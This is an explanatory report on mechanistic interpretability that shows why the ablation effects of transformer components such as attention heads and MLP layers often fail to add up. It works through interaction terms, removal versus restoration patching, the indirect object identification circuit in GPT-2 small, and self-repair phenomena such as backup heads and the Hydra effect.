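# Dividing credit among neural network components whose effects do not add up

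## What is a component's share of a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal workings. Much of this research involves assigning credit. When a language model completes a sentence correctly, researchers ask which of its parts produced the answer and how much each contributed. They usually switch a part off and measure how much worse the network does, and they often report the result as a percentage. The effects of separate parts often don't add up, so a statement like "this part explains 20% of the behaviour" can wrongly suggest that the parts' contributions sum to the whole. The drops in performance from switching off two parts one at a time can sum to far less, or far more, than the drop from switching off both at once.

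Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They suit the question because much of what they compute is a sum.

### How a transformer adds up

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. At each token's position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP layer, a block of neurons that transforms the vector at a single position. This report uses "component" for any part that researchers can intervene on separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Head 9.6 is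 head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

Components add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the original encoding plus the sum of all outputs so far. It also shows that the attention heads in a layer, which textbooks present as a single joined operation, are equivalent to separate heads that run in parallel and add their results.

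At the end the model converts the last position's vector into scores for the next token, the logits. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this step for a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as

logits = (1/σ) × (sum of all component outputs) × G × W

where σ is the root-mean-square size of the final vector, G a learned rescaling and W the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. A last function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If σ stays fixed, every logit is a plain sum with one term per component. But σ depends on all the components together, so the sum is exact only for the run in which σ was measured.

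Researchers then need a number for how well the model did. Training minimises the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. For a narrow task, most researchers prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it because it is nearly additive. A component that always adds 1 to this difference scores 1 whatever the other components do, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. One weakness of the logit difference is that damage that only makes the model less certain can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

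### Switching a component off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative while the rest of the model keeps running. There are three common replacements. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on a different input.

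Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest choice and the hardest to justify, since later components may depend on its average output as a constant offset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) summarises the argument for resampling, which is that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input would produce. Resampling is noisy, though, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts because results varied so much between them.

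How much the choice of ablation method matters depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers ablated the 1% of units most closely tied to each of a set of grammatical rules, once with zeros and once with means. The two sets of performance drops correlated at 0.988 or above in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often are not close to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the three methods as points on one scale of removal, where the data rather than the experimenter determine how much each ablation removes.

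A researcher can swap activations between two inputs in either direction. Given a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in", the researcher can run the clean prompt and insert one component's output from the corrupted run. This is called noising, and the performance lost is the component's removal effect. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's clean output, and the performance regained is its restoration effect. Both results concern only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in the Louvre finds the components that deal with the landmark, while swapping in the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find the ones that store the language.

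Removing a component changes the stream that later components receive, and so changes their outputs. The removal effect includes these downstream changes, and McGrath and colleagues call it the total effect. The direct effect is the component's own term in the sum of logits, with every other component held at its original output. In their 7-billion-parameter model, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because early layers mostly produce inputs for later ones. In the last layers, only the direct effect was substantial. A component that acts at an earlier token position has a direct effect of exactly zero on the prediction, because its information can reach the final position only through an attention head.

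### The standard test case

Most arguments about credit use the same small task as a test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time.

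One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that together do roughly this.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and signal where |
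| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers raise |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

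To check the list, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but remove the information about which name plays which role. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving the 26 listed heads with 87% of the model's performance. This figure, called the set's faithfulness, measures the heads together and not how much of the 87% is due to any one of them, such as head 9.9.

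### What a percentage takes for granted

A percentage depends on what counts as 0% and 100%, and authors choose these differently. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses "loss recovered", a common measure for reconstructed activations that counts the intact model's loss as 100% and its loss under zero ablation as 0%. If the intact loss is 3, the zero-ablated loss is 10 and the loss with reconstructed activations is 3.7, the share recovered is 90%. If a gentler ablation that raises the loss only to 5 set the 0% point instead, the same 3.7 would be a recovery of 65%.

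Other denominators are narrower. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single mechanism explains 76.9% of head 10.7, one of the negative name movers. The denominator is the change in the model's output distribution when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated, and leaving the proposed mechanism running removes 76.9% of that change. The figure therefore measures a share of one head's effect, not how much of GPT-2's performance the head accounts for. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, the best single attention head delivers under 7% of the joint effect of the MLP layers, so the denominator is the effect of a different group of components.

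Even with the endpoints agreed, dividing a behaviour among components assumes something about how they combine. Write P(S) for the model's performance when the components in a set S are intact and all others are ablated. The additive picture is that each component i has a fixed worth w(i), and

P(S) = P(nothing intact) + the sum of w(i) over the components in S.

If effects add up, removing component i lowers performance by w(i) whether or not other components are already missing, and restoring it in a model with nothing else intact raises performance by the same amount. Removing several components lowers performance by the sum of their w(i). Dividing each w(i) by the difference in performance between the fully intact model and one with nothing intact gives shares that add up to 100%. Some shares may be negative, as they presumably would be for the negative name movers, and then the positive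 ones add up to more than 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may therefore appear to have recovered the whole behaviour.

Because logits can be written as a sum of contributions from components, researchers add up the direct effects of attention heads to rank groups of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this but warns that the total may not match the effect of intervening on the heads, since the final normalisation and later components can respond nonlinearly.

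### Two toy cases

Effects can fail to add up with only two components. Suppose a model has components A and B, and its performance is 1 when it gives the right answer and 0 when it does not. When both are ablated, performance is 0.

Suppose first that either A or B alone is enough to produce the answer. If we ablate only A, B still produces the answer, so A's removal effect is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. Ablating both reduces performance from 1 to 0, so the joint effect is 1 even though the separate effects sum to 0. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

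Now suppose that the model needs both A and B. Ablating either one alone reduces the behaviour by 1, the full amount, and so does ablating both. A and B therefore each get a share of 100%, for a total of 200%.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two arrangements as an OR gate and an AND gate, and compare what patching finds in each direction. Removal finds both members of an AND gate but neither member of an OR gate. Restoration starts with A and B both corrupted and repairs one of them, which restores the behaviour of an OR gate but not of an AND gate, so it finds only the members of the OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes running both procedures and combining what they find.

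Real models contain rough versions of both. The IOI name movers and their backups resemble the OR case. The name movers normally write the answer, but when Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three at once, the margin between the two names fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. The S-inhibition heads look more like AND, because they depend on earlier heads for the position of the repeated name and have little to pass on without it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a larger overcount. It ablates communities of heads involved in induction (continuing repeated text), splitting each community into its five strongest induction heads and the rest. In the four models where those five mattered on their own, the effects of the two parts summed to well over the effect of the whole community.

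### Four questions behind one word

In the additive picture one number answers every question about a component's contribution. In the toy cases the questions separate:

| Question about component A | Measurement | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add now? | Direct effect | 0 or 1, depending on wiring | 0 or 1, depending on wiring |
| What is lost without it? | Removal effect | 0 | 1 |
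| What could it do alone? | Restoration effect | 1 | 0 |
| What does it add on average, over all combinations? | Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The direct effect depends on details that the toy cases leave open. If A and B both feed a third component, which alone writes to the output, then A and B have direct effects of 0 and the third component gets all the credit. If A writes the answer and B writes it only when A is missing, A's direct effect is 1 and B's is 0. Ablating A, B or both affects performance identically in the two designs, so these ablations cannot distinguish them.

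When a component is restored alone, its measured effect can include the work of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron in the following layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron's output in a corrupted run recovers the answer, but the neuron needed the head to produce that output. Late components therefore tend to look self-sufficient by this measure, and the early components that supply their inputs get little credit.

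The gap between removal and restoration effects is large in practice. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured both for every head in GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences and corrupted versions with three unrelated names. Name mover 9.9 had the highest restoration effect on the logit difference of all 144 heads, at 2.575, but its removal effect was 0.294, the twelfth highest. By contrast, all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads ranked in the top 26 by removal, and only one of them did by restoration, in 19th place.

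A component's share can be defined as its average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. This avoids having to choose between measuring its effect in the intact model and measuring it with the other components removed. With two components, A and B, there are two orders. If either is enough to produce the behaviour, A contributes 1 when added first and 0 when added second. If both are needed, A contributes 0 when added first and 1 when added second. A's share is ½ in both cases, and B gets the other half, so the shares add up to 100%. However, these shares don't show whether the behaviour would survive the loss of A.

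## Why do separate ablation effects not add up?

Separate ablation effects add up only if each component contributes the same amount whatever the other components are doing. Otherwise, simple arithmetic gives the exact difference between the effect of ablating any set of components together and the sum of their separate effects, without any theory of how the network works.

### Expanding a joint effect

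Write D(M) for the joint effect of a set of components M, which is the performance the model loses when we ablate all of M and leave everything else alone. D(A) is then A's removal effect. For a pair, the interaction is what the separate effects leave over:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

The pair is super-additive if the interaction is positive, meaning that ablating both components lowers performance by more than the two separate drops combined, and sub-additive if it is negative. Once A is ablated, ablating B lowers performance by a further D(A, B) − D(A), which equals D(B) + I(A, B). The interaction is therefore how much B's removal effect changes when A is missing, and also how much A's changes when B is missing.

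With three components, the single effects and the pairwise interactions may still miss part of the joint effect, and a three-way term takes up the rest. The general rule for a set T is

I(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × D(R)

where |T| is the number of components in T, and D of the empty set is 0. Adding the terms back up recovers the joint effect exactly:

D(M) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M

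This is Möbius inversion, a standard result in combinatorics, which Gong and colleagues apply to ablations. Substituting the formula for I into the formula for D(M) makes the joint effect of each smaller subset R appear once for every T that contains R and lies within M, with a sign that alternates with the size of T. If M has k components that R lacks, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is 0, so only D(M) remains.

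Suppose that a model has three components and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, but ablating all three lowers performance by 1. The single effects and pairwise interactions are all 0 and the three-way interaction is 1, so testing every pair would reveal no effect. If the model instead needs all three components, ablating any one or more of them lowers performance by 1. The single effects then sum to 3, the three pairwise interactions are −1 each, and the three-way interaction is +1, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

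A set of n components has 2^n − 1 terms. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is over 67 million terms, and each needs its own ablation. In practice, researchers therefore measure pairs or treat groups of heads as single components.

### The sign flips between removing and adding

The interaction above starts from the intact model and takes parts away. We could also start with both parts ablated and put them back. In the notation of the previous section, where P(S) is the performance with only the components in S intact, the interaction for adding is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

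P(A, B) − P(A) − P(B) + P(neither)

In the same notation, the interaction for removing is P(A) + P(B) − P(A, B) − P(neither), which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

| | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with B only | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction when removing | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
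| Interaction when adding | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

The effects of interchangeable parts are super-additive when we remove the parts and sub-additive when we add them, and the reverse is true for parts that need each other. So we can't infer a mechanism from a sub-additive effect without knowing whether the experiment removed or added parts.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated groups of learned features in a neural network trained on single-cell data and measured how other features responded. For three features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 of the sum of their separate effects, against 0.74 for pairs. Of 5,000 responses, 94.1% were sub-additive and only 0.14% super-additive. The paper's interpretation is that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates that need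 several features at once. But removing parts that need each other also produces sub-additive effects, as the table above shows. Overlapping features can produce the same result, so the data neither establish nor rule out such gates.

The direction also matters to automated searches for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores components one at a time in a corrupted run. If restoring a component changes nothing, the search discards it from the circuit but leaves it restored in the run. Suppose the model needs both A and B. Restoring A changes nothing, so the search discards A. Restoring B then brings the behaviour back, because A is already restored, and the search keeps only B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept only A.

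The interactions measured by removing and restoring a pair of components are guaranteed to be exact opposites only when both are calculated from the same four runs. In experiments on a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the other 142 heads are normally intact when a researcher removes the pair and corrupted when a researcher restores it. The two interactions then come from different runs, so they don't have to be opposites.

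### Removal is restoration plus an interaction

A single component also interacts with the rest of the model taken as a whole. Vaidyanathan and colleagues pair each component with its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. For an attention head, the bypass is the incoming residual stream plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Both the component and its bypass can carry values from the clean prompt or from the corrupted one, which makes four possible runs. Write Y(component, bypass) for the performance in each, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted:

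restoration effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

removal effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Subtracting the restoration effect from the removal effect leaves exactly the interaction, so

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction.

This interaction is defined in terms of adding parts back, so it is negative when the rest of the model can do the component's work and positive when the component and the rest depend on each other. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the sum of what the component restores alone, what the bypass restores alone, and the interaction. The four runs do not determine whether the interaction belongs to the component or the bypass. The component gets credit for all of it when its effect is measured by removal, and for none of it when its effect is measured by restoration.

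In the IOI task the interaction is often the largest of the three numbers. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, in units of logit difference, where each corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names:

| Head | Group | Restoration effect | Interaction | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
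| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.6 has the second-highest restoration effect of all 144 heads, but it ranks 142nd by removal effect because ablating it in the intact model improves performance. Head 5.5 has a large removal effect but a small restoration effect. It helps to detect the repeated name, and restoring it alone does almost nothing in a run where the other heads have detected no repetition.

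### Interaction as curvature

Geometry explains when these interactions are large. Take the residual stream at the point where a component writes to it, and treat everything afterwards, including the final performance measure, as one function Ψ of the stream. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt moves the stream by δ_M through the component and by δ_B through the bypass. If Ψ is a straight-line function, moving the stream by δ_M changes performance by the same amount wherever it starts, and the interaction is 0. If Ψ bends, the starting point matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

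interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs.

For example, let Ψ(z) = z², start at z = 0, and let the component add 2 and the bypass add 3. The output is 25 with both, 4 with only the component, 9 with only the bypass, and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. The formula also gives 12, because the second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

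The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the strongest curvature in the region. It is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of the two movements add, as they do whenever the later computation is linear between the four runs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

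Hand-built models can meet the additive condition. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use its models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and every input pair. The exceptions come from operations that combine two changing quantities, such as a comparison of two counts. Tracr models therefore hardly test whether a method can handle the interactions that make credit difficult to assign in trained models.

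### How far removal and restoration rankings disagree

The interaction depends on the distance between the two prompts, so the agreement between removal and restoration does too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each measure on five tasks and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. For a gender-bias task, it was 0.603.

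The fifth task, Greater-Than, asks the model to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the corrupted version replaces 32 with 01. The correlation was 0.513 even though the prompts differ in only one two-digit number, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to how far the activations move. The correlations were lower in larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. With correlations that low, a head's rank by removal barely predicts its rank by restoration.

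Choosing very similar prompts makes the removal and restoration rankings agree, but it also changes what they measure. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such prompts for exploration, partly because they make restoration more sensitive and removal less sensitive. In IOI, swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 when ranked by removal, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

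### Attention, normalisation and MLP layers

Three parts of a transformer bend the function Ψ, and each can produce interactions of either sign.

MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to their input. Suppose a simplified neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and two earlier components each add 3 to that input. The output is 3 with both components and 0 with one or neither. Ablating one component or both lowers the output by 3, so the pair is sub-additive. If the neuron's output instead rises with its input and levels off at 3, one component is enough to reach the maximum. Ablating one component then has no effect, while ablating both lowers the output by 3.

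Attention uses a softmax to turn scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between two names, and two earlier components each add 2 to the correct name's score, which is otherwise 0. If the other name's score is 0, the correct name gets a weight of 0.98 with both components, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither. Removing either component alone lowers the weight by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48. If the other name's score is 4, the weights are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02. Removing either component alone now lowers the weight by 0.38, but removing both still lowers it by only 0.48.

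Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives how a head's output responds when the input at one earlier position changes. The response has two parts, both proportional to the attention weight on that position. The first is the change in the information the head copies from there. The second is the change in the attention weight, multiplied by the difference between that information and the head's current output. The weight and the current output depend on every position the head attends to, so the effect of a change at one position depends on what is at the others.

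Normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size to produce each layer's input. Suppose the stream has 4 units in a direction unrelated to the answer, and two components each add 3 units in the answer's direction. The normalised answer signal is 6/√(6² + 4²) = 0.83 with both components, 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.60 with one and 0 with neither. Ablating either component alone lowers the signal by 0.23, but ablating both lowers it by 0.83, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.46. Because of normalisation, ablating a component can also change the signal even if the component adds nothing to the answer. If only one of the two helpful components is present, removing the 4 unrelated units raises the signal from 0.60 to 1, so whatever wrote those units appears harmful.

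Gong and colleagues tested the contribution of normalisation by recording the scale that every normalisation step in GPT-2 small used on intact IOI runs, then forcing ablated runs to use the same scales. After they removed the three name movers, the ablation effects of the backup heads still grew 81% as much as they had without this control. Most of the growth must therefore come from attention and MLP layers responding to the removal, or from how the experiment measured it.

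Formulas for the size of these interactions are still too loose to predict it. Khemais derived an upper limit on an attention head's response and tested it on the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model. The limit held at all 12 places tested, but it was 12 to 111 times the measured response. A similar limit on the curvature of normalisation followed by an MLP layer, tested on small transformers, was 650 to 2,400 times too high. Limits for a whole network would multiply such factors across layers.

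Two heads in different layers can interact directly only if the later one reads from directions in the stream that the earlier one writes to. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* estimates how common this is from the weights alone, by comparing each pair's alignment with what chance would produce. The alignment is far from chance in 70–89% of pairs, with some strongly coupled and others less aligned than chance. These figures describe the connections that the weights allow, not how much the model uses them on any particular text.

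### The metric alone can break additivity

Even when components are additive, the choice of metric can make them look redundant. Suppose a model choosing between two tokens prefers the correct one by a margin of 6 logits. Two components each contribute 3 of the 6 and don't affect each other. The loss at a margin of m is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| | Margin | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
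| Intact | 6 | 0.0025 | 99.8% |
| One component ablated | 3 | 0.0486 | 95.3% |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 6 | 0.092 | 9.0 points |
| Joint effect | 6 | 0.691 | 49.8 points |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect when measured in margin units, but to only 13% of it when measured in loss, where the remaining 0.598 is interaction. A researcher who looked only at the loss might conclude that the components compensate for each other, although neither changes when the other is removed.

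Separate effects do not add up because the loss is almost flat when the model is confident and steep when it is wrong. This curve is convex in the margin, so ablating two components that both raise the margin always increases the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction's share of the joint effect depends on the intact margin. Suppose that margin is 0, each ablation alone takes it to −3, and both together take it to −6. The interaction is again 0.598, but the joint effect is now 5.31, so the separate effects account for 89% of it. Components will therefore look far more redundant when measured on text that a model already predicts well than on text it predicts poorly.

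Logit differences remove this source of interaction, and any that remains comes from the network. All the trained-model measurements below use logits.

### Joint effects in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues compared the effect of jointly ablating the late IOI heads in GPT-2 small with the sum of the heads' separate effects. They replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and averaged the results over four samples of 96 prompts, on which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

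| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Random set of the same size | About equal to the joint effect | About equal to the sum |

Neither group is super-additive on its own. If we treat each group as a single component, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. However, Wang and colleagues chose the backups because they respond to the loss of the name movers, so the strong interaction is partly a result of that selection. The random set shows only that ablating heads in general doesn't produce such an interaction.

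For the circuit as a whole, the separate effects instead add up to more than the joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 heads together, replacing their outputs with those from the prompts with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. The removal effects they report for the individual heads add up to 5.66. Interactions among heads that depend on each other evidently outweigh the redundancy among the late ones.

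They then ablated all 144 heads of the model. The logit difference fell by 3.68, compared with 4.75 when they ablated only the circuit, and ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This is because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them in an otherwise intact model lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Ablating them after the circuit has been ablated raises it by 1.08, so by then they are pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives 3.68, up to rounding.

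This undermines percentages that use full ablation as the zero point. For example, dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would make the 26 heads responsible for 129% of what the attention heads do. The 1.44 figure is also not a stable measure of how much the circuit misses, since Wang and colleagues got only 0.46 with mean ablation.

### Pairs of components

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the pairwise interactions between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply them with information. All 36 were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as we would expect for parts that work in series, because losing the recipient matters less once the supplier is gone. They sum to −3.49, much larger in size than the circuit's overall shortfall of 0.91, so positive terms elsewhere must cancel most of that sum.

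Some of those positive terms don't come from redundancy. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover all had positive interactions, summing to 2.62. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers performance by 1.21, and ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25, so adding the separate effects gives almost no change. Ablating both actually lowers performance by about 0.60, because head 10.7 does only half as much harm once head 8.6 is ablated. We therefore can't infer from a positive interaction that two components are interchangeable unless we also know that both are helpful.

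MLP layers show the same mixture of positive and negative interactions. On the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLP layers in GPT-2 small with their averages over prompts whose year ended in 01. Ablating layer 1's MLP lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating layer 2's lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The later MLPs rely on the output of layer 0's MLP, and its interactions with each of the next three were negative, between −0.286 and −0.391.

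There is less evidence from larger models. Khemais searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using five pairs of names. The search covered all 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers and allowed at most six components per circuit. Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each, Khemais set the first head and the first MLP layer found to zero, separately and then together. The joint effect differed from the sum by 12%, 33% and 7% of the combined size of the two separate effects. These figures don't estimate a typical interaction, because they come from three pairs on single examples and the search had selected the components for their importance. In the 7% case, both components were helpful and the pair was sub-additive by 0.117 logits. Khemais looked for a rule that predicts the sign of the interaction from the two single effects and found none. The curvature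 formula may explain this, since an interaction depends on the direction in which the earlier component moves the stream and on how sensitive the later one is to that direction, and neither can be read from the size of a single effect.

A close match between predicted and actual joint effects may be a coincidence. In five small transformers trained on a synthetic task, Khemais ablated sets of components spread over several layers and compared the effect with the sum of the components' direct contributions. Part of the gap between the two appeared even when layers were ablated one at a time, and the rest appeared only when they were ablated together. The median sizes of these two parts were 0.31 and 0.59 logits, but the median size of the whole gap was only 0.30 because the parts often cancelled. For one pair of heads in neighbouring layers, the first part was 3.85 logits and the whole gap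 only 0.11.

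## What is self-repair and what produces it?

In self-repair, ablating a component changes what happens later in the network, and the change offsets part of the damage. Ablation effects can also fail to add up without any such change, as in the previous section's example of a neuron whose output levels off. Researchers first saw self-repair in the indirect object identification (IOI) task and described it as spare heads taking over from ablated ones. Later work found that this describes only some cases. In others, a component that lowered the answer's logit lowers it less after the ablation, or the final normalisation rescales what remains.

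### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a corrupted sentence, but only along routes to the logits that avoid all other heads. Three heads raised the logit difference noticeably more than the others. They gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average and copied almost any name they attended to.

Most groups in the circuit contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some name movers. They ablated the three known ones together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had hardly affected the output before became the main contributors. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and didn't belong to another group, and named them backup name movers.

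Of the eight heads, four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behave like name movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the subject's second appearance. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 gives the indirect object 29% of its attention in the intact model but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After they removed the name movers, it added 0.21, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero.

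Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't act as backups by changing their own output, because the ablated name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and heads in the same layer run in parallel. Path patching includes routes through later MLP layers and the final normalisation, so any growth in the measured influence of these two heads must come from those routes.

The two negative name movers also reduced the damage. After the ablation, both lowered the right answer less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. Wang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why or how the compensation happened, but suggested that dropout might be responsible. Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's activations to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them.

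### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked token. For each of the 32 layers, they compared the direct effect with the removal effect. Ablating most layers lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of input.

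To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time at the last token position and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. When they ablated layer 18, for example, the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They concede the name is inexact, because sometimes only one attention head becomes more important, and the network as a whole still performs worse.

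In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit, and lowered it most when the attention layers raised it most. McGrath and colleagues call this "erasure". After the ablation, these MLP layers lowered the logit less.

They illustrate the difference with a toy network whose output is x + f, where x is an early component's contribution, normally 2, and f is a later component's response. Under erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is present. Under self-repair in the strict sense, f is 0 when x is intact and 2 when x is missing, so the output is always 2. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, so we can't tell from a removal effect of zero whether x normally produces the whole output, as under self-repair, or is cancelled before it reaches the output, as under erasure.

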